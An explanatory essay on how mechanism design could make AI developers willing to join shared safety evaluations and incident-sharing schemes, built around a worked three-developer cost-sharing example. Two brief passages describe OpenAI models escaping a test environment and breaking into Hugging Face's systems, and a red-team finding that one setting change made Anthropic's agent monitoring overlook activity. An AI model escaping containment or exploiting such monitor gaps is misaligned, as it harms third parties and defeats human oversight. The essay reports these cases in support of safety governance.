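# Whether welfare-maximising mechanisms can make AI developers want to join shared safety evaluation and incident-sharing schemes

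## What developers are asked to join, and what it means for joining to pay

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for group decisions when each member knows something the others do not. A common aim is to maximise total welfare, the sum of everyone's gains minus the costs. A rule can achieve that and still leave one member worse off than if it had stayed out, and that member may refuse to join if nobody can compel it.

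Outside evaluators, industry bodies and governments now ask the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to let others test their models and to tell others when something goes wrong. Much of this testing and reporting is still voluntary.

### Shared evaluation and incident sharing

In a shared evaluation scheme, several developers submit models to common or third-party safety tests. How much each developer hands over varies. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts model access into three grades. With black-box access, evaluators question a model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access covers everything, including the ability to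 retrain the model. Evaluators may also want information about training data and safeguards, as well as time for testing, which has ranged from none before release to more than 20 business days.

A pilot in early 2026 is an example of extensive sharing by developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how each company used and monitored AI in its own work. In return, each company got a private report, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR also published an industry-wide report that the companies had no right to veto.

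An incident-sharing scheme instead asks developers to give each other, or a common body, reports of failures and near misses. One proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), from a coalition of more than 120 organisations that includes Nvidia and Cisco. Under the draft described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a member would file a confidential report within four business days of an incident, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and explain its repairs within 90 days. It would also preserve the evidence, including the prompts and the tools the AI system used. In return, members would receive an analysis of recurring failures and advice on security controls. Organisations whose systems an AI agent had broken into would get prompt notice. According to Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), SAFE might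 also publish reusable tests and detection rules for the wider industry. A developer that had never filed a report could use those too.

### Voluntary sharing and required reporting

This kind of sharing differs from the incident reporting that some laws require. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the two. It is an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions so that everyone learns. Incident reporting begins when an event meets a set definition, and the company then reports it to an authority for oversight. Such reporting is usually required by law, though a company may also report voluntarily. For example, the ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for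 Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, include notifying the government.

California requires AI developers to notify the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* sets out. The California Legislature exempted those reports from public-records requests and set a civil penalty for non-compliance. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In the EU, providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the AI Office, a duty that the European Commission (2025) restates in draft guidance. The United States has no broad federal equivalent, as Merken and Scarcella reported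 for Reuters in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026).

These duties leave large gaps. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require developers to share the lessons with the rest of the industry. The think tank GovAI identifies this weakness in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Whether other companies learn from such an incident therefore still depends largely on which schemes developers choose to join.

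The two channels can also interfere with each other. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will rationally share less if taking part in a sharing forum triggers a duty to report.

### What joining costs, and what it might bring

The most obvious burden of joining is staff time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines the most demanding form of evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the company with access like an employee's. Engineers, security staff and lawyers have to vet the evaluators, issue them with company devices and escort them around sensitive systems, on top of their existing work. A long evaluation may also delay a release.

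Giving evaluators access to a model risks leaking the developer's confidential information. An evaluator may be able to work out the model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returns, and an evaluator who reviews several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another.

A developer that publishes a safety warning can also reveal its progress to rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability and can publish proof of it. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a competitor who reads the warning learns something about the laboratory's progress and may speed up its own research. In the model, laboratories with the most valuable leads lose most from this and withhold warnings more often. There is little evidence for this outside the model. Anthropic warned in April 2026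 about the hacking abilities of its Claude Mythos Preview model, and OpenAI expanded a cybersecurity programme shortly afterwards, but Ding accepts that public records cannot establish whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

Joining can also expose a developer to legal risk. A candid incident report sets down what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that such a report would be very useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Evaluations carry a similar risk, as when a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. SAFE's draft contains no formal safe harbour, which is a legal promise to prevent or limit the use of a company's disclosures through the scheme against it. *AI Security Priorities*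 (2026) also lists antitrust concerns and contractual restrictions as legal barriers, and suggests funding sharing bodies partly through membership fees, which would add to the cost of joining. Charnock and colleagues note that voluntary assessments could expose well-intentioned developers to legal and reputational risk while shielding those that stay out.

The benefits, such as early warning of problems, are less certain. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found, among other things, that changing a single setting made the system misclassify the activity of internal AI agents, so monitors were much less likely to look at it. Anthropic could not have known beforehand that this work would find such a flaw. The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members' first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements, but its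 brief does not describe any.

Joining may also give developers credibility. Companies know their own systems best, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that their statements are less credible than those of an assessor with no conflict of interest. How much this credibility benefits a developer depends on whether customers and regulators take notice.

A developer may also join in the hope of having fewer accidents. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face episode temporarily slowed its model development and that it "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Avoiding one such episode might save enough to pay for a lot of evaluation. But nobody can say in advance which accidents a given evaluation would prevent, and part of the saving goes to the would-be victims rather than to the developer.

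In their study of external access, Charnock and colleagues reason that the benefits to companies might exceed the costs, since companies often undergo outside assessments that no law requires. This is fair evidence about the companies that took part, at the level of access they chose to give, but not about those that stayed out.

### Three developers and a bill of 12

Suppose developers A, B and C are considering a shared evaluation programme that costs 12 in total. The programme is worth 10 to A, 6 to B and 3 to C, after each allows for its own staff time, leaks and legal risk. The total value is 19, so the programme creates a surplus of 7. If the three split the cost equally, each pays 4. A comes out 6 ahead and B 2 ahead, but C ends up 1 behind, so C would refuse to join despite the overall surplus.

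In economics, a *mechanism* is a rule that turns what participants report into a decision and, if money changes hands, *payments*. A participant's *type* is what it knows privately about its own values, costs or risks. In the example, C's type is the 3. The *outside option* is what a developer gets if it does not join. It can vary by type, as in *Bargaining Mechanisms for One-Way Games* (2015), and a developer with an established reputation for safety might well lose less by staying out than a newcomer would. In the example, the outside option is zero for everyone, which amounts to assuming that the programme collapses if any developer refuses to join.

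Joining must be worth at least as much to a developer as staying out. This requirement is called the *participation constraint*, or individual rationality. *Incentive compatibility* means each participant does best by telling the truth. *Budget balance* means participants' payments cover the scheme's cost without an outside subsidy.

Let θᵢ be the type of developer i, θ the list of all types, and θ₋ᵢ the types of everyone except i. The mechanism picks a decision k(θ), which costs c(k), and charges developer i a payment tᵢ(θ). Developer i values the decision at vᵢ(k, θᵢ) and has an outside option worth oᵢ(θᵢ).

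| Term | In symbols | Equal split among A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from joining | uᵢ = vᵢ(k(θ), θᵢ) − tᵢ(θ) | 6, 2 and −1 |
| Total welfare, developers only | Σᵢ vᵢ(k(θ), θᵢ) − c(k(θ)) | 19 − 12 = 7 |
| Participation constraint | uᵢ ≥ oᵢ(θᵢ) | Fails for C, since −1 < 0 |
| Incentive compatibility | vᵢ(k(θ), θᵢ) − tᵢ(θ) ≥ vᵢ(k(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) − tᵢ(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) for every false report θ′ᵢ | Holds if the programme runs and charges 4 whatever anyone reports |
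| Budget balance | Σᵢ tᵢ(θ) ≥ c(k(θ)) | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 |

The incentive condition in the table is the strict version, in which reporting truthfully is a developer's best choice whatever the others report. In a weaker version, which economists call Bayesian, truthful reporting only has to be best on average over the others' types.

So the equal split fails on participation alone. If everyone knew the three values, charging A 7, B 4 and C 1 would fix this and leave all three better off. But only C knows that its value is 3, and if charges rise with reported values, each developer has a reason to understate its own.

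Another option is to give everyone a veto. Wang (2022), in *Machine Learning Approaches to Automated Mechanism Design for Public Project Problem*, describes households that might build a swimming pool and split the cost equally, but only if all of them agree. Under this rule, no household gains by lying or pays more than the pool is worth to it, and the payments always match the cost. But one household that values the pool at less than its share can block it for everyone. Among the three developers, the veto would spare C a loss of 1 but give up a surplus of 7.

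### When a developer does the sum

Whether joining is worthwhile also depends on when the developer decides. Suppose C must decide before it has built the model it will submit. It believes the programme is equally likely to be worth 9 or 3 to it. The average is 6 and its share of the bill is 4, so C expects to gain 2 and signs. This is the *ex ante* stage, before a developer knows its type, and the constraint is E[uᵢ] ≥ E[oᵢ(θᵢ)], where E is the average over all types.

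Some months later C has its model and knows that the value is 3, so it now expects to lose 1. At this *interim* stage a developer knows its own type but not the others', and the constraint has to hold for each type separately: E[uᵢ | θᵢ] ≥ oᵢ(θᵢ). *Bargaining Mechanisms for One-Way Games* treats this version of the constraint as the most natural. This version suits a company that already has a model and a fair idea of its faults.

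The last stage, *ex post*, comes when the results are in. B's value of 6 might be an average of 10 if the tests come back clean and 2 if they turn up something embarrassing. B joins because it expects to gain 2, but it ends up either gaining 6 or losing 2, and if it loses, it would rather have stayed out. An ex post constraint requires uᵢ ≥ oᵢ(θᵢ) in every case that can arise. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) makes explicit that, if the mechanism involves a lottery, this includes every outcome of the lottery.

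Any rule that passes the ex post test also passes the other two, but the extra protection can reduce revenue. *On Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* (2011) gives an example in which two bidders each value an item at 10 but can spend no more than 5. If the seller tosses a coin for the item and charges both bidders 5, each expects to break even and the seller collects 10. If the loser must not end up worse off, only the winner pays and the seller collects 5. An evaluation programme funded by its members' fees would likewise keep less money if members could reclaim their fees after a bad result.

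METR's pilot gave participants something close to ex post protection. A company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR sought that approval only after preparing the private reports. The four named companies stayed, but readers of the public report cannot tell whether any others left.

Timing matters less for the budget. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) restates a standard result for buyers and sellers whose types are independent. If participation only has to hold at the interim stage, an organiser who can break even on average can rearrange the payments to break even every time, without changing who trades or giving anyone a reason to lie.

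### Whose welfare

The surplus of 7 counts only the three developers. Safety testing also helps others who will never sign an agreement, such as users and the companies whose systems a runaway agent might attack. If the public's gain is 5, the surplus rises to 12, but C still loses 1.

If the bill rises from 12 to 22, it exceeds the programme's total value to the three developers, which is 19, by 3. With the public's benefit included, the programme still has a net gain of 2, so a rule that maximises welfare with the public included would go ahead. But however the developers split the bill, at least one would pay more than the programme is worth to it. To avoid that, somebody else would have to contribute at least 3.

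Claims about the value of shared evaluation often count its benefits to everyone, not just to the developers deciding whether to join. Charnock and colleagues conclude that the benefits of embedded assessments substantially outweigh the risks, but they include benefits to evaluators and outsiders as well as developers. A developer's lawyers could agree that all these benefits are real and still advise against joining, because some of them go to others.

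A developer may also want to join a scheme that does the public no good. In Ding's model, if a laboratory's only reason to issue a warning is to avert an accident that would hurt it too, the warning lowers the overall accident risk, even after accounting for the rival that speeds up in response. This is no longer guaranteed once somebody pays the laboratory to issue warnings, because the payment can make a warning worthwhile for the laboratory even when the faster race adds more risk than the warning removes.

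## The theorem that maximising welfare makes taking part worthwhile

If a mechanism always maximises total welfare, no group of participants gains by staying away from it. *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer, 2015) proves this for a very broad class of preferences, and a revised version appeared in *Games and Economic Behavior* (Brandl et al., 2019). Yet developer C loses 1 by joining a programme that maximises the three developers' total welfare.

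The two results are compatible because "taking part" means something different in each. In the theorem, a participant gives its views on a decision that will apply to it whether or not it takes part, whereas C is deciding whether to let the decision apply to it.

### What the theorem covers

Suppose a group has to choose from a fixed list of alternatives, such as several drafts of a testing standard. Participants report how much they value each alternative, and the mechanism returns a *lottery* that maximises the total welfare of those who reported. A lottery gives each alternative a probability. For example, it could give drafts 1 and 2 a half chance each, or select draft 1 with certainty.

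If some of the group stay away, the mechanism maximises the welfare of the rest and may replace the original lottery, p, with a different one, p′. Brandl and colleagues' participation condition requires that the absentees' total welfare be no higher under p′ than under p. The condition must hold for any number of absentees short of the whole group.

This resembles the participation constraint, uᵢ ≥ oᵢ(θᵢ), but the outside option is whatever the others decide when the participant stays away, including any payment they charge it.

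### The proof

With ordinary expected utility, the proof takes two comparisons. Let G(p) be the expected welfare under p of those who might stay away, R(p) that of the rest, and W(p) the total, so that W = G + R. With everyone present the mechanism picked p although p′ was available, so W(p) ≥ W(p′). With only the rest present it picked p′ although p was available, so R(p′) ≥ R(p). Therefore

G(p) − G(p′) = [W(p) − W(p′)] + [R(p′) − R(p)] ≥ 0.

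Moving from p′ to p cannot make the rest better off, since p′ was the best they could do. If total welfare still does not fall, the newcomers must gain at least as much as the rest lose.

Brandl and colleagues regard this case as obvious. They extended it to people who do not follow expected utility theory. That theory requires, for example, that anyone who prefers lottery p to lottery q also prefers a coin toss between p and a third lottery to a coin toss between q and the third. In experiments, people systematically violate this requirement. Some people also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

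Skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility, which the mathematician Peter Fishburn introduced in 1982, allows for both. It assigns each pair of lotteries a number φ(p, q), which is positive when the person prefers p to q. Skew-symmetric means swapping the lotteries flips the sign, so φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p). Bilinear means the value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of its parts. Expected utility is the special case φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q).

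A lottery p now maximises welfare if the sum of everyone's φ(p, q) is at least zero for every other lottery q. Sometimes no single alternative passes that test. In an example from Brandl and colleagues, one participant values a, b and c at 4, 2 and 0. Another prefers b to a, c to b and c to a, each by 3. When their preferences are added together, b beats a by 1, c beats b by 1 and a beats c by 1, so only a lottery with a one-third chance of each maximises welfare. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that at least one welfare-maximising lottery exists.

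The proof then needs one extra step. Writing φ with a subscript for each group's sum,

φ_G(p, p′) = φ_W(p, p′) − φ_R(p, p′) = φ_W(p, p′) + φ_R(p′, p) ≥ 0.

The second equality uses skew-symmetry. Both terms on the right are at least zero because p was best for everyone together and p′ was best for the rest.

### Two converses

A mechanism can satisfy the participation condition without maximising welfare. For example, a committee that adopts draft 1 whatever anyone reports gives nobody a reason to stay away, because staying away doesn't change the outcome. So Brandl and colleagues had to add conditions to show that participation implies welfare maximisation.

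The first converse puts two conditions on participants' possible preferences. For every possible preference, the exact opposite must also be possible (symmetry), and every alternative must be the unique best choice for some possible group (non-imposition). The mechanism must also meet two conditions. Duplicating every participant must leave the outcome unchanged (homogeneity), and if an alternative is the only welfare-maximising lottery, the mechanism must pick it. Under these conditions, any mechanism that satisfies participation maximises welfare.

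The 2015 version proves the second converse in full. This converse keeps symmetry and homogeneity but replaces the other conditions with two on the mechanism. Every alternative must win under some set of reports, and adding two participants with exactly opposite preferences must not change the outcome (cancellation).

Both proofs work by contradiction. Suppose the mechanism picks p when x would raise the group's welfare by 1. With 100 copies of the group, the outcome is still p by homogeneity. Now suppose 100 copies of the group's exact opposites join, who jointly prefer p to x by 100, along with a few participants who mildly favour x. The originals and their opposites cancel out, so the mechanism must choose x. But the newcomers would together have been better off staying away, which would have left p in place.

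Symmetry is a demanding condition for safety testing, because if one developer could gain 6 from a programme, another would have to be able to lose exactly 6 from it.

### Voters who do better at home

Many familiar voting rules do not maximise a sum of utilities, and some of them can leave people worse off for voting. Suppose 12 voters choose among drafts a, b and c by eliminating the draft with the fewest first choices and transferring its votes. Three voters rank them a, b, c; four rank them b, c, a; and five rank them c, a, b. Draft a is eliminated first, its three votes pass to b, and b wins by 7 to 5. If two more voters join and rank the drafts a, b, c, the first-choice totals become 5, 4 and 5. Draft b is then eliminated and its votes pass to c, which beats a by 9 to 5, so by voting the two newcomers have changed the winner from their second choice to their last.

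Fishburn and the political scientist Steven Brams called this the no-show paradox. A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. In *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox*, Moulin (1988) proved that with at least four alternatives and 25 voters, any rule that picks a single winner, and always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one, sometimes makes a voter better off not voting. With three alternatives or fewer, some such rules avoid the problem. Rules that award points for each place in a ranking also avoid it, but they sometimes pass over a Condorcet winner.

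Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, lowered the threshold from 25 voters to 12, using a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. They also found a rule for four alternatives that avoids the paradox with up to 11 voters. A committee the size of the Frontier Model Forum, with six members, could therefore choose among four drafts without giving anyone a reason to skip the vote, if it picked its rule carefully. Kemeny's rule, which looks for the ranking that agrees most with the voters' own, can already fail with four voters. Even with only three alternatives, Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) proved in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* that the only homogeneous Condorcet-consistent rules to escape the paradox are versions of maximin, which favours the alternative whose worst head-to-head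 result is least bad.

Another solution is to allow lotteries. If each voter's comparison of two alternatives is scored as +1, 0 or −1, a Condorcet winner also maximises welfare. When there is no Condorcet winner, the mechanism chooses by lottery, and the theorem still applies.

Suppose three voters rank the drafts in the orders a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. The mechanism gives each draft a one-third chance. If the first voter leaves, any lottery between b and c becomes optimal. If the mechanism then picks b with probability λ, the first voter's score for taking part rather than leaving is ⅔(1 − λ), which is never negative.

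This result depends on how voters compare lotteries. Here a voter prefers one lottery to another if the first is more likely to produce the better draft. Moulin's impossibility returns under a stricter test, which requires taking part to be at least as good for every set of utilities that fits the voter's ranking.

### The assumptions, with three developers

The theorem applies directly to A, B and C if the testing programme is compulsory. Suppose a regulator will either run it and charge each developer 4, or not run it. The regulator adds up the net gains of the developers that respond to its consultation and runs the programme if the sum is positive.

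| Who responds | Sum of their net gains | Decision | Results for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 7 | Run | 6, 2 and −1 |
| A and B | 8 | Run | 6, 2 and −1 |
| A and C | 5 | Run | 6, 2 and −1 |
| B and C | 1 | Run | 6, 2 and −1 |
| C alone | −1 | Do not run | 0, 0 and 0 |

C loses 1 whether or not it responds, so responding makes it no worse off. A and B together gain 8 by responding, compared with leaving the decision to C.

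Now suppose C leaves without paying. If A and B go ahead and publish everything they learn, C still gets its full benefit of 3, instead of ending up with −1. The theorem does not cover this choice, because it compares two decisions that both apply to C. Making C willing to join when the others would go ahead without it requires a stricter condition.

Because the outcome binds even those who stay silent, participants may respond just to avoid a heavy loss. Suppose the regulator could also split the bill in any way it liked. If C stayed silent, the best plan for A and B would be to run the programme and charge C all 12, leaving C with a loss of 9. C cannot do worse by responding, so the participation condition holds. But it holds because the plan would serve only A and B if C stayed silent, so it is little evidence that C would have chosen to be part of such an arrangement.

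The theorem also assumes truthful reports. In the compulsory programme, C, which would lose 1, could claim that it would lose 9. The reported sum would fall to −1, the regulator would drop the programme and its surplus of 7 would be lost, but C would get 0. The proof only compares an honest report with silence, so it does not rule out profitable lies like this one. Even if others lie, an honest developer still never does worse by responding than by staying silent, because the proof for a single participant uses only what the others report, true or false.

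The theorem also excludes payments that depend on what participants report. Each alternative can come with a fixed bill, as this one does, but a participant's report doesn't change that bill. Payments that depend on reports can make honesty worthwhile, though they raise the question of who would fund them.

Finally, the condition for groups concerns their summed welfare, so a group can gain while one of its members loses. Suppose the programme is worth only 3 to B as well, so the net gains are 6, −1 and −1. If only B responds, the regulator drops the programme. If A and C respond too, it goes ahead. Together A and C gain 5, but A gains 6 and C loses 1. This matters if a trade association responds on behalf of its members. A developer deciding for itself has more protection, because the condition also holds for each participant alone. Once A and B have responded, the programme runs whatever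 C does, so C loses nothing by responding.

### A voice in the rules, or a promise to follow them

The theorem fits the case of a developer deciding whether to help write a standard it will have to follow anyway. California's and the EU's incident-reporting duties, for instance, apply to covered developers whether or not they commented on the drafts. A federal standards body could work the same way. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, has proposed one modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of US brokerage firms, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). FINRA draws its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Lawfare explains that organisations of this type write binding rules that the government can approve or change.

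Even here the theorem applies only approximately, because regulators do not simply add up the gains of everyone who responds, and a committee that votes by majority may run into Moulin's paradox. Still, a developer that cannot escape the rules usually risks little by arguing for better ones.

Submitting a model for evaluation is a different decision. If a developer declines, no evaluator tests its model on terms the others have chosen. The developer keeps its weights, staff time and secrets, and it may still learn from what the others publish. The same is true of voluntary incident reports. Rivalry can make staying out even more attractive. *Sharing Information with Competitors* (2018) points out that an agent may prefer not to take part if sharing would shrink its advantage over the others, even when the only options are to share everything or nothing.

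Some bodies combine the two decisions. If members write the rules and only members have to follow them, a developer gets a say only by accepting the obligations. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a standards body that could work this way, which the three companies plan to launch without government oversight. If C joined on those terms, it would pay 4 and its vote would not change the outcome.

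### When taking part has a cost

The theorem leaves out the time it takes to respond to a consultation. Suppose responding lowers a developer's payoff by 0.1. If C expects A and B to respond, it ends up with −1.1 by responding and −1 by staying silent. A and B also have a reason to stay silent, since the programme goes ahead without any one of them. If all three stayed silent and the regulator then did nothing, A would lose 6 to save 0.1. So the stable outcome is that either A or B responds and the other two stay silent.

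More generally, a developer will respond only if the chance that its response changes the decision, multiplied by what it gains when that happens, exceeds the cost of responding. The theorem guarantees only that this expected gain is not negative, so even a tiny cost can outweigh it for a developer with little influence.

Suppose developers are deciding how strict a standard should be, and each loses the square of the distance between the chosen level and its preferred level. Total welfare is then highest at the average of the participants' preferred levels. A developer whose preferred level is d away from the average of n others gains d²(2n + 1)/(n + 1)² by taking part. With nine others, the gain is 0.19 for a developer 1 unit away and 4.75 for one 5 units away. If taking part also carries a burden equivalent to a loss of 1, only the developer with the more extreme preference joins. With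 99 others, that developer would gain only about 0.5 and would stay out too.

Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner (2000) found the same pattern in *Meetings with costly participation*, which uses a much more general model of meetings that end in a compromise. A block of moderates stays away, and only a small share of a large population attends. Osborne and colleagues (2004) corrected an example in the paper that had wrongly ruled out outcomes with an odd number of attendees, but a block of moderates still stayed away in the corrected version.

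Evidence for this comes from an industry in which firms could speak at meetings about a rule that applied to all of them. Turner and Weninger (2004), in *Meetings with costly participation*, studied 87 firms in the clam fishery off the US mid-Atlantic coast. Between 1990 and 1998, a regional council set the total catch at public meetings, and most firms had to pay their own travel costs to attend. Attending could make a difference. The council later raised the limit for one species by 10%, mainly at the industry's request, when its staff had recommended 5%. Even so, only 27 of the 87 firms attended any of the 19 meetings. Those firms owned about two vessels on average, compared with 0.2 for the rest, and were based 92 miles closer to the meetings.

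Firms with extreme interests were also more likely to attend. Some owned mostly boats and processing plants and wanted a larger catch, while others owned mostly fishing quota, which becomes more valuable when the catch is smaller. In the regressions, this effect appeared only in years when the catch limit constrained the industry and so gave the two sides something to disagree about. Turner and Weninger could not tell whether large firms were more likely to attend because they had more at stake or because they knew more about the clams.

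The same forces would probably shape a compulsory AI standard. A large developer with a policy team and a strong view would send people to the drafting meetings, while a small one with moderate views might not, even though it would have to follow the standard. One remedy is to lower the cost of attending, as Athens did when it began paying citizens roughly a day's wage to attend its assembly after absenteeism became common.

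Another option is to change how the body counts votes. In *Linear voting rules*, Grüner and Tröger (2018) looked for the rule that maximises welfare when a society chooses between two options, taking part is voluntary and costly, and payments are impossible. The best rule gives votes for the two options different weights and keeps a default unless the weighted sum reaches a threshold. It produces more welfare than standard quorum rules, which require a minimum turnout.

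## Payments that reward each member for its contribution, and who covers the deficit

A scheme that can pay and charge its members can make every developer want to join and tell the truth, but the members' payments then usually fall short of the scheme's cost.

### The pivotal mechanism, step by step

The *pivotal mechanism* charges each participant for the effect of its report on the others. Economists also call it the Clarke mechanism, or VCG after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves.

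Suppose A, B and C truthfully report that the testing programme is worth 10, 6 and 3 to them. The reports add up to 19, which exceeds the cost of 12, so the organiser runs the programme. The organiser then works out what each developer owes by considering what it would have done if that developer had reported zero.

Without A, the reports add up to 9, which is less than the programme's cost of 12, so the organiser would have cancelled it and B and C would have paid nothing. A's report makes the programme run, and B and C would be 3 worse off if they had to bear its cost (9 − 12), so A pays 3. Without B, the reports still add up to 13 and the programme still runs, so B pays nothing. C pays nothing for the same reason.

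| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the programme | 10 | 6 | 3 | 19 |
| Value to the other two | 9 | 13 | 16 | |
| Would it run without this developer? | No | Yes | Yes | |
| Payment | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Gain from joining | 7 | 6 | 3 | 16 |

A's payment, 12 − 9, does not depend on what A reports. If A reported 5 instead of 10, the programme would still run and A would still pay 3. If A reported 2, the programme would not run and A would lose its gain of 7. Exaggerating doesn't help either. If the programme were worth only 2 to A and A claimed 4, it would pay 3 for something worth 2. So each developer does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. Nobody pays more than the programme is worth to it, so everybody wants to join.

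But the organiser has collected 3 and owes 12, so someone must cover the other 9. The gap arises because the mechanism gives each developer the full amount that developer adds to total welfare. The surplus is 7 with all three developers, 0 without A, 1 without B and 4 without C, so A adds 7, B adds 6 and C adds 3. These contributions total 16, which is 9 more than the surplus the programme creates.

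The organiser could instead charge each developer 4 in advance and ask it to report its net gain, which is 6, 2 or −1. No single report would change the decision, so nobody would owe anything extra. This version of the pivotal mechanism covers the cost and gives developers no reason to misreport, but C again loses 1 and would refuse to join.

### A test for every possible payment rule

Krishna and Perry's *Efficient Mechanism Design* (1998) gives a test for whether any rule can keep C and also cover the cost.

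Let W be the total welfare from the efficient decision, which is the sum of the developers' values minus the cost if the programme runs and zero if it doesn't. Suppose the organiser sets payments so that developer i ends up with W − Kᵢ, where Kᵢ is a charge that i's own report cannot affect. Developer i then does best when W is as large as possible, so it reports truthfully.

With n developers, these payoffs add up to nW − ΣKᵢ. The programme itself creates only W, so outsiders must supply the difference, (n − 1)W − ΣKᵢ. For the scheme to pay for itself on average, therefore,

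ΣKᵢ ≥ (n − 1)E[W].

The organiser wants each Kᵢ to be as large as possible, but it doesn't know the developer's type and the charge must be acceptable to every type. The largest such charge is

Kᵢ = min over θᵢ of (E[W | θᵢ] − oᵢ(θᵢ)).

Krishna and Perry call the type at this minimum the "most reluctant". It is usually the type that values the programme least if staying out is worth nothing, but it could be a developer with an established reputation if the value of staying out varies.

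The pivotal mechanism charges each member the surplus the others could achieve without that member, which is 0 for A, 1 for B and 4 for C. The charges total 5 and (n − 1)W is 14, so the deficit is again 9.

The test applies to all truthful, efficient payment rules because they can differ only by a constant in the expected payoff they give each participant. Suppose the programme becomes slightly more valuable to C. C benefits from the increase only if the programme runs, so its expected payoff must rise by the increase times the chance that the programme runs. The efficient decision rule fixes that chance, so the rise is the same under every such payment rule. Williams (1999), in *A characterization of efficient, bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms*, proved that each of these rules gives participants who know only their own types the same expected payoffs as some member of the Groves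 family, which includes the pivotal mechanism.

Krishna and Perry then showed that the version which leaves the most reluctant type indifferent to joining collects the most money. If this version runs a deficit on average, every other version does too; otherwise, a balanced scheme exists. Makowski and Mezzetti (1994), in *Bayesian and Weakly Robust First Best Mechanisms*, had already characterised the mechanisms that are efficient, balance the budget and leave participants willing to join once they know their types.

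### How much the organiser knows

Suppose everyone knows that the programme is worth between 9 and 11 to A, between 5 and 7 to B, and between 2 and 4 to C. The programme is then certain to be worth its cost. Each Kᵢ is 6, so they add up to 18, more than the 14 the scheme needs. The organiser can collect 16 by charging flat fees of 9, 5 and 2, without asking for any reports, and nobody will refuse.

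Now suppose the organiser knows much less. A's value could be anywhere from 0 to 20, B's from 0 to 12 and C's from 0 to 6, with every value in each range equally likely. The averages are still 10, 6 and 3, and the programme is worth its cost 82.5% of the time.

| | A | B | C | Total | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest charge, values known to within 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 14 |
| Largest charge, values from 0 to 20, 12 and 6 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 8.8 | 15.1 |

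The scheme now falls short by 6.3 on average, against an average cost of 9.9. Krishna and Perry prove more generally that if each participant's value might be as low as zero, and the project might be worth more than it costs, then no efficient mechanism that everyone is willing to join can always cover the cost.

The test assumes that payments are in money, that each developer's value depends only on what it knows itself, and that the types are independent, so that learning one developer's value reveals nothing about another's. The types must also form a continuous range, because gaps can let an organiser collect more than the test allows. Krishna and Perry give an example of an auction in which one bidder's value is either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. The seller can charge this bidder an entry fee of ⅙ when its value is in the higher range without tempting it to pretend that its value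 is in the lower one.

The assumption that participants' values are independent is probably the weakest one for AI developers. They train similar models in similar ways, so a company that finds a serious flaw in its own model has reason to suspect that its rivals' models share it. Xi and Xie (2021), in *Strength in Numbers*, note that correlated values can make an efficient, self-financing scheme possible, because an organiser can use one participant's report to check another's. But the organiser has to know exactly how the values are correlated, and no one knows this for the benefits of safety testing.

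### When everyone knows the values

The test is much easier if everyone knows the values. Each developer then has only one possible type, so Kᵢ is W − oᵢ and the condition reduces to W ≥ Σoᵢ. Any programme worth its cost passes if outsiders get nothing, but the test is harder to pass if outsiders can benefit while the others go ahead, because Σoᵢ is then larger.

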